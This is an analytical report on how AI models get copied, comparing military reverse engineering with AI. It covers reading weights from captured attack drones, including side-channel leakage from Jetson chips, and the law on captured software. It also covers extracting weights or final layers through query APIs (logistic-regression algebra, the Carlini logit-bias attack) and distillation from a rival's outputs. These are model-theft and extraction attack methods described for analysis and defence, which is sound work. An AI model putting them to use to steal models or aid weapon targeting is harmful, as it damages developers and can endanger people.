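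The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that almost succeeding is of little use with weapons like these. They wrote that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

Shahryar Pasandideh and Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars whose views the Gillis had criticized, replied in the same journal in *Correspondence* (2019). Horowitz, who has since served in the Pentagon, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?* that AI, commercial manufacturing and fifty-year-old guidance technology have put precise weapons within reach of practically every country.

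LUCAS fits Horowitz's argument, but it does not refute the Gillis. They argue in War on the Rocks that better radar has left designers of modern aircraft even less room for error. That is true of any drone that has to survive and return, but LUCAS does not have to do either. If one is faulty, its owner loses $35,000, and the next one may get through. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because both could accept that a weapon is easy to copy unless small defects ruin it.

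### How far this applies to AI models

An AI developer needs most of its know-how only until training is finished, because any computer can then copy the weights, whereas a manufacturer needs its know-how for every fighter it builds. The copy is exact, so the Soviet problem with metric aluminum does not arise. The weights also contain the results of the developer's trial and error in a form that works even if nobody understands it, so a thief doesn't have to repeat the experiments. Chinese engineers with stolen drawings of an American fighter still had to learn how to build an engine.

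Running a stolen model takes equipment. Weights that fill two terabytes occupy the entire memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and serving many users at once requires more chips. The thief also needs software to run the model, and has to write it if the owner's version was not stolen too. This is ordinary engineering, similar to what companies do whenever they set up an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, and much of the software is public. Farley's point about law matters more here, since a government that cannot stop people from copying a file can still restrict the sale of chips.

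Distillation has more in common with the Tu-4. The copier sees what the original does and has to reproduce it with its own components. It usually starts from a model it already has, as Tupolev started from an engine Soviet factories could already make. It then has to choose the questions, discard bad answers, pay for the computing and test whether its model has improved. A developer that has never trained a large model would struggle to do this, even with millions of good answers.

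But a student model can be useful despite many defects. A chatbot that solves somewhat fewer problems than its teacher can still write software or answer customers, and its developer can correct it later. For ordinary uses, at least, distillation is therefore more like copying a Shahed drone than an F-22. A small drop in accuracy matters more in a model that aims a weapon, because it could lead to attacks on the wrong people.

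An army that copies a model also has to fit it into its equipment and routines. It needs suitable cameras and processors, operators who know when to distrust the model, and commanders who will change their plans based on its output. The Gillis expected military AI to demand heavy investment and long experience for these reasons, and thought imitation would get even harder as weapons became more autonomous. That seems right for whole weapon systems, but not for the model weights inside them. Horowitz makes a related point in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. He says a technical breakthrough does not mean a government has adopted the technology, and American companies could lead in AI while the US military lags in using it. A military that steals the technology can face the same delay.

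The Gillis' argument should apply best to making the next model. Having the weights does not give a copier the methods and data that Toner counts as separate secrets, or the engineers' experience of keeping thousands of chips working together for months. The copier would also need the chips.

Even here, the comparison with fighters is imperfect. Training methods exist largely as code and written notes, which are easier to steal and reuse than a machinist's skill with metal. AI researchers also publish a lot and change employers, taking some of what they know with them. And unlike a captured bomber, a stolen model can help build its successor by writing and checking code. The Gillis wrote in 2019 that machine learning could complement human designers but not replace their creativity and intuition. Models have improved so much since then that this is no longer a safe assumption. Tacit knowledge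 is therefore a less certain protection for a leading AI developer than for a maker of jet engines.

### Owning a copy and making its successor

A country can own a good copy without being able to develop the next version. China broke off a licensing agreement with Russia in 2004 to build its own version of the Su-27 fighter, the J-11. At one point the J-11's engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the Russian aircraft. In 2016 China bought 24 Su-35s, heavily upgraded descendants of the Su-27, from Russia. The Gillis concede that they don't know why China bought them, but the purchase suggests that years of building the older aircraft had not enabled China to make anything as good as the new one.

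The Soviet Union gained more from copying the B-29. Tupolev's bureau enlarged its copy, the Tu-4, into the Tu-85, which was over 50 percent heavier than the B-29, had nearly twice its range, and first flew in January 1951. The government cancelled the Tu-85 after two prototypes in favor of the Tu-95, a much faster design from the same bureau. But copying the B-29 had forced Soviet industry to learn to make new alloys and equipment, and the engineers could reuse those skills.

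Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* that a country has to go through long and costly trial and error before it can produce the most advanced weapons, and that shortcuts help only to a limited extent. Duplicating a model's weights skips the trial and error, so the copier gets a working model at once but very little practice in making one. Distillation teaches more, because the copier has to train a model, but the copier must still wait for the original developer to make advances first unless it also does its own research. MiniMax, for example, had to wait for Anthropic to release its new model, and turned to it within a day.

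## Recovering a model from captured hardware

A one-way attack drone with an onboard model carries the model's weights toward the enemy, and some of these drones land intact. Whoever recovers one may be able to copy the model, depending on what the drone stores and how well its makers protected that data.

### What a captured drone holds

An autonomous drone needs a processor fast enough to run its model on live video. Ukrainian examiners keep finding the same processor, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, in Russian weapons, and it was also in the Zaporizhzhia Molniyas. The drone computer's storage holds the model's weights and the program that feeds camera images to the model and turns the results into steering commands. It also holds mission data, such as a route and terrain images, and may hold flight logs.

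The V2U is a Russian attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometers. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, its onboard Jetson Orin computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used neural network that finds and labels objects in images. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile phone networks, so they probably relied on an operator to some extent. Those from October and November had no modem or other communication link. Without a link, the drone has no control signal to jam, but it must carry everything it uses to choose a target, and anyone who captures it gets all of that.

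The Lancet, a more expensive Russian munition, depends more on people and equipment on the ground. A reconnaissance drone finds the target, and a ground station selects it and sends the Lancet coordinates and pictures. One Lancet operator described an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. CSIS connects it with IRRA, the image-analysis software on the same manufacturer's reconnaissance drones. An enemy who captured only a Lancet would therefore probably get the part of the system that guides the final approach but not the part that searches the landscape.

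Two drones with the same airframe can also carry very different software. When CSIS published its study in April 2026, the mass-produced Molniyas had only a basic homing system. The operator picked a target, and the onboard computer tracked it as a moving patch of contrast without recognizing what it was. Three months later, the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia contained code that listed target types.

Training usually happens away from the deployed hardware. The Russian company Kronshtadt developed a system called Mushtra-E that retrains recognition networks at air bases, headquarters and field units, using pictures from the user's own aircraft. The drone then carries the resulting weights but not the training pictures.

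### What published teardowns recovered

Published accounts of captured drones describe the electronics in detail but give little information about the AI models. The table compares five weapons. The entry on the Monokhrom missile comes from The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The entry on the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed, comes from UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*.

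| Weapon | What examiners report finding | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Unencrypted terrain images, and code showing the types of target | Whether anyone copied or ran the recognition model |
| V2U, 2025 | A Jetson Orin, reportedly a YOLOv5 network, and other software | How drones in a group recognize one another |
| S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile, 2026 | A Jetson Orin made in March 2025 | What the missile uses it for |
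| Upgraded Geran-2 | 97 foreign components | Whether AI steers the drone around air defenses |
| Hornet, 2026 | Airframe and electronics, plus protocols and data libraries if a Russian designer's claim is true | Whether the Russians have the weights |

Published teardowns emphasize parts because that serves their publishers' aims. Ukrainian military intelligence says its findings help identify critical foreign components and block their supply, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026). It has no reason to tell Russia about any weakness it finds in a Russian model. Ukrainian specialists also study the software. Radio Svoboda's *Що бачить російський дрон* describes a hidden workshop where an electronic warfare unit reads the code of captured Russian drones almost around the clock. The lack of any mention of weights in published teardowns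 is therefore weak evidence that nobody recovered them.

Hardware lists for the same drone model sometimes differ. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* lists the V2U's computer as a Leetop A203, while the CSIS study lists a Jetson Orin on a Leetop A603 board. The examiners may have had drones from different batches.

Investigators learned the most about purpose from the Molniyas. Their system had reportedly learned to recognize propane tanks, which explains why the operators sent them to a gas station. Accounts of the images differ. Meduza describes terrain images that the Russians had loaded to keep the drone on course, while Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* describes investigators examining pictures and mapping that the drone made during the flight. The drone may have stored both. The difference matters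 because a record of the flight could help investigators locate the launch site.

Software can also reveal plans. Engineers had already turned the V2U into a reconnaissance aircraft by replacing the warhead with batteries and adding a parachute. The software that Ukrainian analysts recovered suggested that cargo versions were under development, which they could not have inferred from measuring the airframe.

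A teardown can also cast doubt on a manufacturer's claims. Kronshtadt advertised AI assistance for its large Orion drone, but Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found no onboard computer of the kind such software normally needs.

The Russian work on the Hornet is harder to assess. In May 2026 the Russians reportedly had the hardware but not the software. In July, Life.ru reported that the onboard computer used a chip found in most modern smartphones. Vesti.ru's *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (2026) gives more detail on Dmitry Kuzyakin's December claim. He said the engineers had put the drone's electronic brain into a "cybernetic sleep" and made it fly missions, find targets and destroy them in simulation until they understood how it worked.

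Taken literally, this means that they fed a captured computer false sensor data so that it behaved as if it were flying. They could do that without reading the weights, because a drone that stores its model in encrypted form still has to decrypt it to fly, and it will then react to whatever images it receives. Kuzyakin mentioned protocols, libraries and data, which would fit either a full extraction or a good simulator. Using such a simulator would be a form of querying, as described earlier, that the owner could neither see nor stop. According to Life.ru, the engineers want to apply lessons from the American developers' mistakes and achievements to highly autonomous Russian drones.

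### What decides whether the weights can be read

The basic protection is encryption at rest, which makes the drone's stored files unreadable without a key. An engineer can unlock a server by hand, but a drone has to start in a field and perhaps restart in midair, so the key usually has to be on board. If the key is in the same storage as the files, whoever finds the drone can use it to decrypt them.

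Secure hardware is meant to solve this problem. The manufacturer stores the decryption key in a part of the chip that ordinary software cannot read, and the chip uses the key only after checking that the startup software is genuine. Someone who connects the storage to another computer then sees encrypted data. The Jetson Orin supports this protection, but developers have to set it up, and the developers of the Zaporizhzhia drones evidently had not. Perhaps they expected the warhead to destroy the computer, or thought the software was not worth protecting.

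The launch crew could instead load the key just before takeoff, into memory that loses its contents without power. If the battery breaks loose in a crash, the key is gone. But a brief power failure in flight would also erase the key, and the drone could no longer restart its model.

A drone can also be designed to erase its data when it is lost. Erasing the encryption key is enough to make encrypted files useless. An impact, a lost link or an opened case could trigger the erasure, but a trigger sensitive enough to work in every crash may also go off after a rough launch. Explosives are cruder and can fail, as they did in the Zaporizhzhia drones whose computers the investigators read.

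Shumlianskyi, citing Russian analyses, reports that the Hornet has a programmable self-destruct mode that can work differently in different configurations. The Russians still collected a large amount of Hornet debris, but they had not obtained the software by May. The debris may contain no readable storage, in which case its capture is no great loss to the manufacturer. Encryption or crash damage could also explain the failure, and Euromaidan Press does not give a reason.

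### Leakage from a working chip

Encryption at rest does not protect a model while it is running, because the chip has to calculate with the decrypted weights. Each calculation uses a little power and gives off a weak electromagnetic field, and both vary slightly with the values being processed. An analyst who takes enough measurements can infer the weights statistically. Researchers first developed this technique, called a side-channel attack, to recover secret keys from devices such as smart cards.

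*BarraCUDA* (2023) applied it to two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. The Orin Nano belongs to the same family as the computers in the Russian drones. The researchers recovered weights and biases, the constants that a network adds to its sums, from real-world image networks. The Jetson Nano stored weights as 16-bit numbers and the Orin Nano as 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so a correct inference on the Orin Nano gives the exact stored weight. On the Jetson Nano, the measurements took ten days and aligning them took another one or two.

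Finding out which type of network a device runs is easier than recovering its weights. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) describes an attack that used emissions from a Jetson Nano to tell several popular designs apart. The designs were "easily distinguishable", and a trained classifier could identify them automatically. Knowing the design helps an analyst start recovering the weights, because it shows how many there are and how they fit together.

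Ten days is not a long time for an army that has a captured drone to study. But the BarraCUDA attack assumed a working device and known inputs, and a crashed drone may provide neither. The result also comes from a laboratory, and no published teardown mentions such measurements. They would have been unnecessary in Zaporizhzhia, where the files were readable. Leakage matters for better-protected weapons, whose designers might otherwise assume that locking a key inside the chip is enough to protect the model.

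### What the weights provide and what they lack

Anyone who holds a model's weights can test it as often as they like and see how confident it is in each answer and how that confidence changes when a detail in the picture changes. In the Zaporizhzhia case, a defender with the recognition model could test thousands of pictures of propane tanks under nets, behind screens or in different paint before spending money on any of these. The defender could do this privately, without using up a drone, and could also look for weaknesses that nobody had thought of.

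Such tests could also answer questions that observation has not. V2Us fly in groups of six or seven, and if air defenses hit one, the others take evasive action and regroup. CSIS thinks they may recognize each other by markings on their wings but calls this an inference from pictures. An analyst who had the model and the program around it could test this by showing them images with and without the markings and comparing the responses.

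The weights are also fairly easy to run. Nvidia says the Jetson Orin is widely available from resellers, so a captor can buy the same computer and put the model on it. Adapting the model to another weapon may also be easy. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies are developing standalone AI software that works on various types of drone. This design would also help a captor move the software to its own drones. Further training could then teach the model to recognize different vehicles.

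A drone's behavior depends on both the model's weights and the program that runs the model. An object detector such as YOLOv5 returns a list of possible objects, each with a label and a confidence score. The surrounding program prepares the image, sets the minimum score and selects which of several trucks to attack. An analyst who has the weights without this program can tell which objects the drone would detect but can't reliably predict how it would respond.

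The captured hardware also lacks the training data, which may be worth more than the model. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine. Drones that use those models don't need to carry any of the footage. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists computing power and long testing in varied battlefield conditions among onboard AI's other requirements. A captor can retrain the model on its own footage, but must first collect and label it.

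A captured model also goes out of date, because the captor has only the version that crashed and later versions may differ. Within about three months, the V2U no longer had a modem, and Russian analysts said the Hornet's makers quickly change its design in response to combat experience.

The value of a captured model depends heavily on how much its developer added to what was already public. White compares a captured model to institutional experience, since its weights encode years of observation and refinement. That comparison may hold for a model that a military has trained for years on its own combat footage, but it is less convincing for the V2U. Anyone can download YOLOv5 with weights already trained on everyday objects, so a captor would gain only what the Russians had added. Ukraine probably gained more from knowing which targets the drone had been trained to attack than from having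 another copy of the network.

### The law of captured military software

Armies have long had a legal right to keep captured enemy weapons. Writing for the Lieber Institute, White argues that this right also covers the software inside them. White relies partly on the Hague Regulations of 1907, which allow an army to seize movable state property that is useful for military operations. The other source is Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which defines military objectives. White reasons that if a state may dismantle a captured radar to understand its design, it may also extract, analyze and reverse engineer a model from a captured drone.

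Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would violate international law. White asks whether a captured model becomes new in this sense when the captor substantially retrains it before putting it into service, but leaves the question open. The captor would seldom have the enemy's original review, and White observes that it may be of little help once the model has learned from different data.

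The case for a right to keep the software has some weak points. Article 53, the Hague provision White cites, deals with armies occupying foreign territory. A Russian drone that falls in Zaporizhzhia lands on ground Ukraine itself holds, so Ukraine's right to keep it comes from the older custom of war booty. White notes that scholars dispute whether this custom survives as a separate doctrine, although they generally accept that a state may keep the equipment it captures. Article 52 does not provide this right, because it concerns what an army may attack.

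Copying a file also differs from seizing a radar because the enemy still has the original. Lawyers disagree about whether data count as an object. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, thought they do not. A private company may also own the model in a weapon that a state has bought. Article 53 allows an occupying army to seize privately owned munitions, but the army must return them and settle compensation when peace comes. It is unclear how the duty to return them would apply to a copied model.

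White may understate the duty under Article 36. The article covers the "acquisition or adoption" of a new weapon, and a weapon taken from an enemy is new to the army that took it. On this reading, the captor has to review the model before using it, even without changing it. But a program that labels trucks in pictures is arguably not a weapon until somebody builds it into one, in which case the lawyers should review the complete drone. Neither reading settles how large an update has to be to require another review, which is a problem for a system like Mushtra-E that is supposed to retrain networks repeatedly in the field.

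Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews new weapons under its own rules. No outside body checks the reviews, and states rarely publish them. Reviewers of a captured model would have to rely almost entirely on tests, because the enemy would still have the training data and the developer's records.

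## Copying a model through its answers

A captured drone may contain the file of its model's weights, but a chatbot's customer gets only answers. A customer can calculate every weight of a simple enough model from its answers, but nobody can do that with a large language model. Anyone who wants to copy one from its answers has to train another model to answer in much the same way.

### Calculating the weights

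In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tried to calculate the weights of models hosted on commercial services from Amazon and BigML. These services trained models on data that businesses uploaded, then answered queries to those models. The researchers attacked models they had trained in their own accounts.

Their simplest target was logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. With two inputs,

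*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

The attacker chooses *x*₁ and *x*₂ and sees *p*, but doesn't know *w*₁, *w*₂ or *b*. They can compute *z* from *p*, because *z* equals the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the three unknowns, so three well-chosen queries are enough to find them.

Suppose the weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is 0.5:

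| Query (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | *w*₁ + *b* = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | *w*₂ + *b* = −0.5 |

Subtracting *b* from the last two equations gives *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = −1. Rounding the probabilities to three decimals causes an error of less than half a percent.

Copying a logistic regression with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 queries, however much data its owner used to train it. The logistic regressions that Tramèr and colleagues copied took 41 queries on average and never more than 113, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. If a service returns only "yes" or "no", the attacker has to search for the inputs at which the answer flips. This search took up to 100 times as many queries for some kinds of model.

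### Why large networks are harder

A neural network computes many weighted sums, puts each through a simple nonlinear function, and feeds the results into another layer of sums. The attacker therefore can no longer rearrange the equations to isolate each weight. The attacker can still guess the weights and adjust them until the guessed network reproduces the answers, but this search can end at weights that are only close to the originals. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a network with 2,225 weights and biases. Their copy agreed with the original on 98.2 percent of test inputs with 1,112 queries, and on 99.96 percent with 11,125.

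*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to calculate the weights of some small networks directly. It works on ReLU networks, whose units output zero until their weighted sum becomes positive. If an attacker changes the input steadily in one direction, the output follows a straight line, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. The attacker can calculate that unit's weights from the change of slope at the kink, though finding their sign takes an extra step. Once the attacker has found every kink, they can calculate the next layer with ordinary algebra.

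The researchers did this for two-layer networks and needed answers accurate to about sixteen digits. Others later extended the approach to deeper networks, including one with 1.2 million weights, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

Language models have several features that defeat such methods. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, point out that these models take tokens (words or pieces of words) as input, so an attacker can't change the input by a tiny amount and watch for a kink. Most also don't use ReLU units. They contain components the older methods can't handle, return rounded numbers, and are far larger than any network those methods had recovered.

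Jagielski and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed to copy some networks grows exponentially with the network's width. Such a network can output zero for nearly every input and something else in one tiny region. An attacker who never queries that region has no sign that it exists, just as an air force cannot record a radar's wartime reserve mode before the crew uses it.

### The final layer of a language model

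Carlini and colleagues succeeded by working backward from the output. A language model turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Its final layer converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next. The hidden state has a few thousand numbers, but the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

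A very small model might have a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, *a* and *b*, with a final layer that gives the tokens the scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. A customer who sees the scores (2, 1, 3), (0, 4, 4) and (5, −1, 4) may notice that the third score is always the sum of the other two. Only two of the three scores can vary freely, so the hidden state must contain two numbers.

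For a real model, the customer collects the scores for a few thousand random prompts and uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to count how many independent ways the scores vary. When the researchers tested this on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, the count stopped rising at about 2,048, the true size of its hidden state. The same calculation also gives the final layer, with one ambiguity. In the three-token example, the customer can't tell whether the hidden state contains *a* and *b* or, say, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, because either pair would produce the same scores with a matching final layer.

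No commercial service returned all the scores. OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise the score of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. By raising a few tokens at a time and comparing them with a fixed one, the researchers could reconstruct the full list. OpenAI gave permission for the tests and confirmed the sizes.

| OpenAI model | Size of hidden state | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the final layer |
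|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness at about the same time. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated the size of gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden state at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

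Carlini and colleagues recovered only a small part of each model. In LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model on which they also tested the method, the final layer has about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4 percent. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers and no immediate practical consequences of knowing this one, although the size of the hidden state is a clue to the size of the whole model. The result mattered mainly because nobody had extracted exact information about the weights of a commercial language model before.

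OpenAI and Google changed their services in response, which made the attack impossible or more expensive. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, reports that providers restricted the log-probabilities and logit bias that the attack relied on. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave any access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

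The 2025 work also shows how expensive the next step would be. Nearly all language models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the final layer, so every hidden state lies on a sphere, which the final layer stretches into an ellipsoid. Someone who worked out the ellipsoid's exact shape could remove part of the ambiguity that Carlini and colleagues had left. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a model with a million weights, but the cost of the queries rises steeply with size. They estimated that the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. They roughly extrapolated that the calculation for the largest of these would take thousands of years.

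Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) have since got further into the network under laboratory conditions. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, they recovered a complete transformer block, the unit that a language model repeats many times. The block had just over a million weights, and recovering it took less than half a query per weight because each answer contained 256 numbers. Even when the original block rounded its numbers heavily, the copy's output differed from the original's by less than 1 percent.

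But Zheng and colleagues knew the design of the block, fed it any numbers they chose instead of words, and read its raw output, none of which a chatbot's customer can do. The blocks were also artificial, made for the experiment. They describe parallel work by another team that recovers several layers at once, again from small artificial models and with a full view of the model's final internal state. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), a theoretical study of the same problem, describes its setting as simplified and without immediate implications.

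Outsiders can still learn a commercial model's dimensions. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) presents a method for estimating the number of layers, the size of the hidden state and the total number of weights with less access than earlier methods needed. A competitor can use these estimates to work out roughly what the model costs to run, but not how to build it.

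### Accuracy and fidelity

Someone copying a model without access to its weights has to decide how the copy should resemble the original. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish accuracy, how often the copy is right, from fidelity, how often it gives the same answer as the original, even when the original is wrong. Suppose a recognition model labels ninety of a hundred vehicles correctly but mistakes the other ten, all tractors, for tanks. A copy that labels all hundred correctly has 100 percent accuracy and 90 percent fidelity. A copy that makes the same ten mistakes and no others has 90 percent accuracy and 100 percent fidelity.

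A rival company needs accuracy, because its customers want correct answers and it gains nothing by copying another company's errors. A military force that wants to deceive the model needs fidelity, because it is looking for those errors. If it is testing whether a net over a tank will fool the model in an opponent's drone, a copy that is better than the original at spotting tanks could give the wrong answer. An army that wants to use the copy in its own drones needs accuracy, as the rival company does.

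A copy can come close to the original model's accuracy after only a few hundred queries. Jagielski and colleagues copied a model that read house numbers in street photographs with 97.4 percent accuracy. They had the model's 73,257 training pictures but not the labels. After asking the model to label just 250 of the pictures, they trained a copy that was 95.8 percent accurate.

High fidelity is harder to reach by training. The researchers tested this with a model that sorted small pictures of clothing, and gave the attacker the original's training data and other advantages. The copies agreed with the original on about 93 percent of ordinary test pictures. They agreed on only 67 percent of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misreads them, and on 60 percent of random noise inputs. Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so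 two models can learn the same task and still differ on unusual inputs. When the researchers repeated the original's random choices exactly, agreement on ordinary pictures rose only to 93.7 percent, because tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic remained.

Those percentages come from a small model and may not hold for larger ones. The pattern is still a problem for an enemy force, whose camouflage and decoys are unusual inputs by design. But the copy only has to agree with the original on the few kinds of disguise the force is considering, and the force can try the most promising disguises on the real system.

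The distinction between ability and fidelity also matters for language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of copying a model from its text alone, with Llama 3.3 70B as the original and a model about a ninth of its size as the copy. The methods ranked differently on the two measures. A method that suits a rival company may therefore be a poor choice for an enemy force.

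### Learning from probabilities and from text

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argued that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain useful information. A model that recognizes a photograph of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still one many times higher than it gives "carrot". A smaller student model trained to match these probabilities also learns that BMWs look more like garbage trucks than carrots.

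Because such probabilities are so small, they would hardly affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every score *z*ᵢ by a number *T*, called the temperature, before converting the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

If the scores are 10, 4 and 1, for example, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 has this effect:

| Answer | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 5 |
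|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.7% | 68% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 21% |
| Carrot | 1 | 0.01% | 11% |

The student computes its own probabilities *q*ᵢ at the same temperature, and training reduces the loss

*L* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the developer knows the correct answers, it can add the usual penalty for getting them wrong, with a lower weight. It also multiplies *L* by *T*², because a higher temperature otherwise weakens the loss's effect on the weights. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

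Hinton and colleagues tested the benefit on a speech recognition model. Trained on all the data, the model correctly identified 58.9 percent of short stretches of sound. Trained on 3 percent of the data, it identified 44.5 percent when it learned from the correct labels alone and 57.0 percent when it learned from the teacher's probabilities. In another test, they removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training pictures. After they corrected a single constant, the student recognized 98.6 percent of 3s, although it had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probability the teacher gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

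A customer of a typical chatbot sees no probabilities. The copier sends a question *x*, receives an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and trains the student with the plain next-token loss:

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *q* is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote, given the question and the answer so far. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes the copier's aim as reducing the average of such a loss over all the questions and answers it has collected.

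Text shows which token the teacher picked but not what else it might have picked. After "The driver parked the", the teacher might give "car" a probability of 60 percent, "truck" 25 percent and "van" 10 percent. If the teacher writes "car", the student learns only to make "car" more likely. The full distribution would have given the student a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens.

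The copier can recover some of this by asking the same question many times. Over many samples, "truck" will appear about a quarter of the time, and the next-token loss will push the student toward the same probabilities that Hinton's loss at *T* = 1 would. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that probabilities estimated from up to 16 samples per passage ranked the passages in much the same order as the true values. But a token with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a million samples, so it is impractical to recover the small probabilities that Hinton and colleagues found so useful.

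In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert concludes that distillation in the original sense is impossible through a commercial API. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what companies do with a rival's answers.

Developers can use richer methods on models whose weights they hold. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token, which gives the student detailed feedback on its own mistakes. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trains a separate expert model for each subject and then uses this method to combine them into one. Qwen3's developers report that it gave better results than reinforcement learning with about a tenth of the computing time. Someone who had stolen a model's weights could also use the method, but a rival who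 can only buy the model's text cannot. This is one reason the owner of a strong model can make a better small version of it than a rival can.

The number of answers a copier needs depends on what it wants to copy. Diao and colleagues distinguish between copying one skill, such as mathematics or programming, and copying a model's general ability to follow instructions. Copying general ability requires questions from a wide range of fields, and typically far more questions, so a copier with a limited budget can get more by concentrating on one valuable skill.

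### Four uses of a stronger model

A developer can use another company's model to do more than write answers for a student to imitate. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, identifies four uses, which enter at different stages of training:

- In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text.
- In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers.
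- In reinforcement learning, it attempts difficult problems and receives a reward when it succeeds, which makes the strategies that worked more likely.

The most direct way to use a stronger model is to have it write tasks, solutions and examples as synthetic data, which the developer can use at any stage of training. Pre-training takes trillions of tokens, which limits the role of synthetic data there, but fine-tuning needs much less. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, had a fine-tuning set of about 20 billion tokens. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange with a chatbot, so a set that size would take 800,000 to two million exchanges.

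Interconnects reports that researchers have often seen training on a teacher's answers make the student worse, because of subtle interactions between datasets. The developer has to experiment to find out which answers help.

Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, can be more valuable than the answers. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the trace shows how to reach it. Developers use traces in fine-tuning and sometimes in pre-training. DeepSeek, for example, published small models made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama on traces from its own R1 model.

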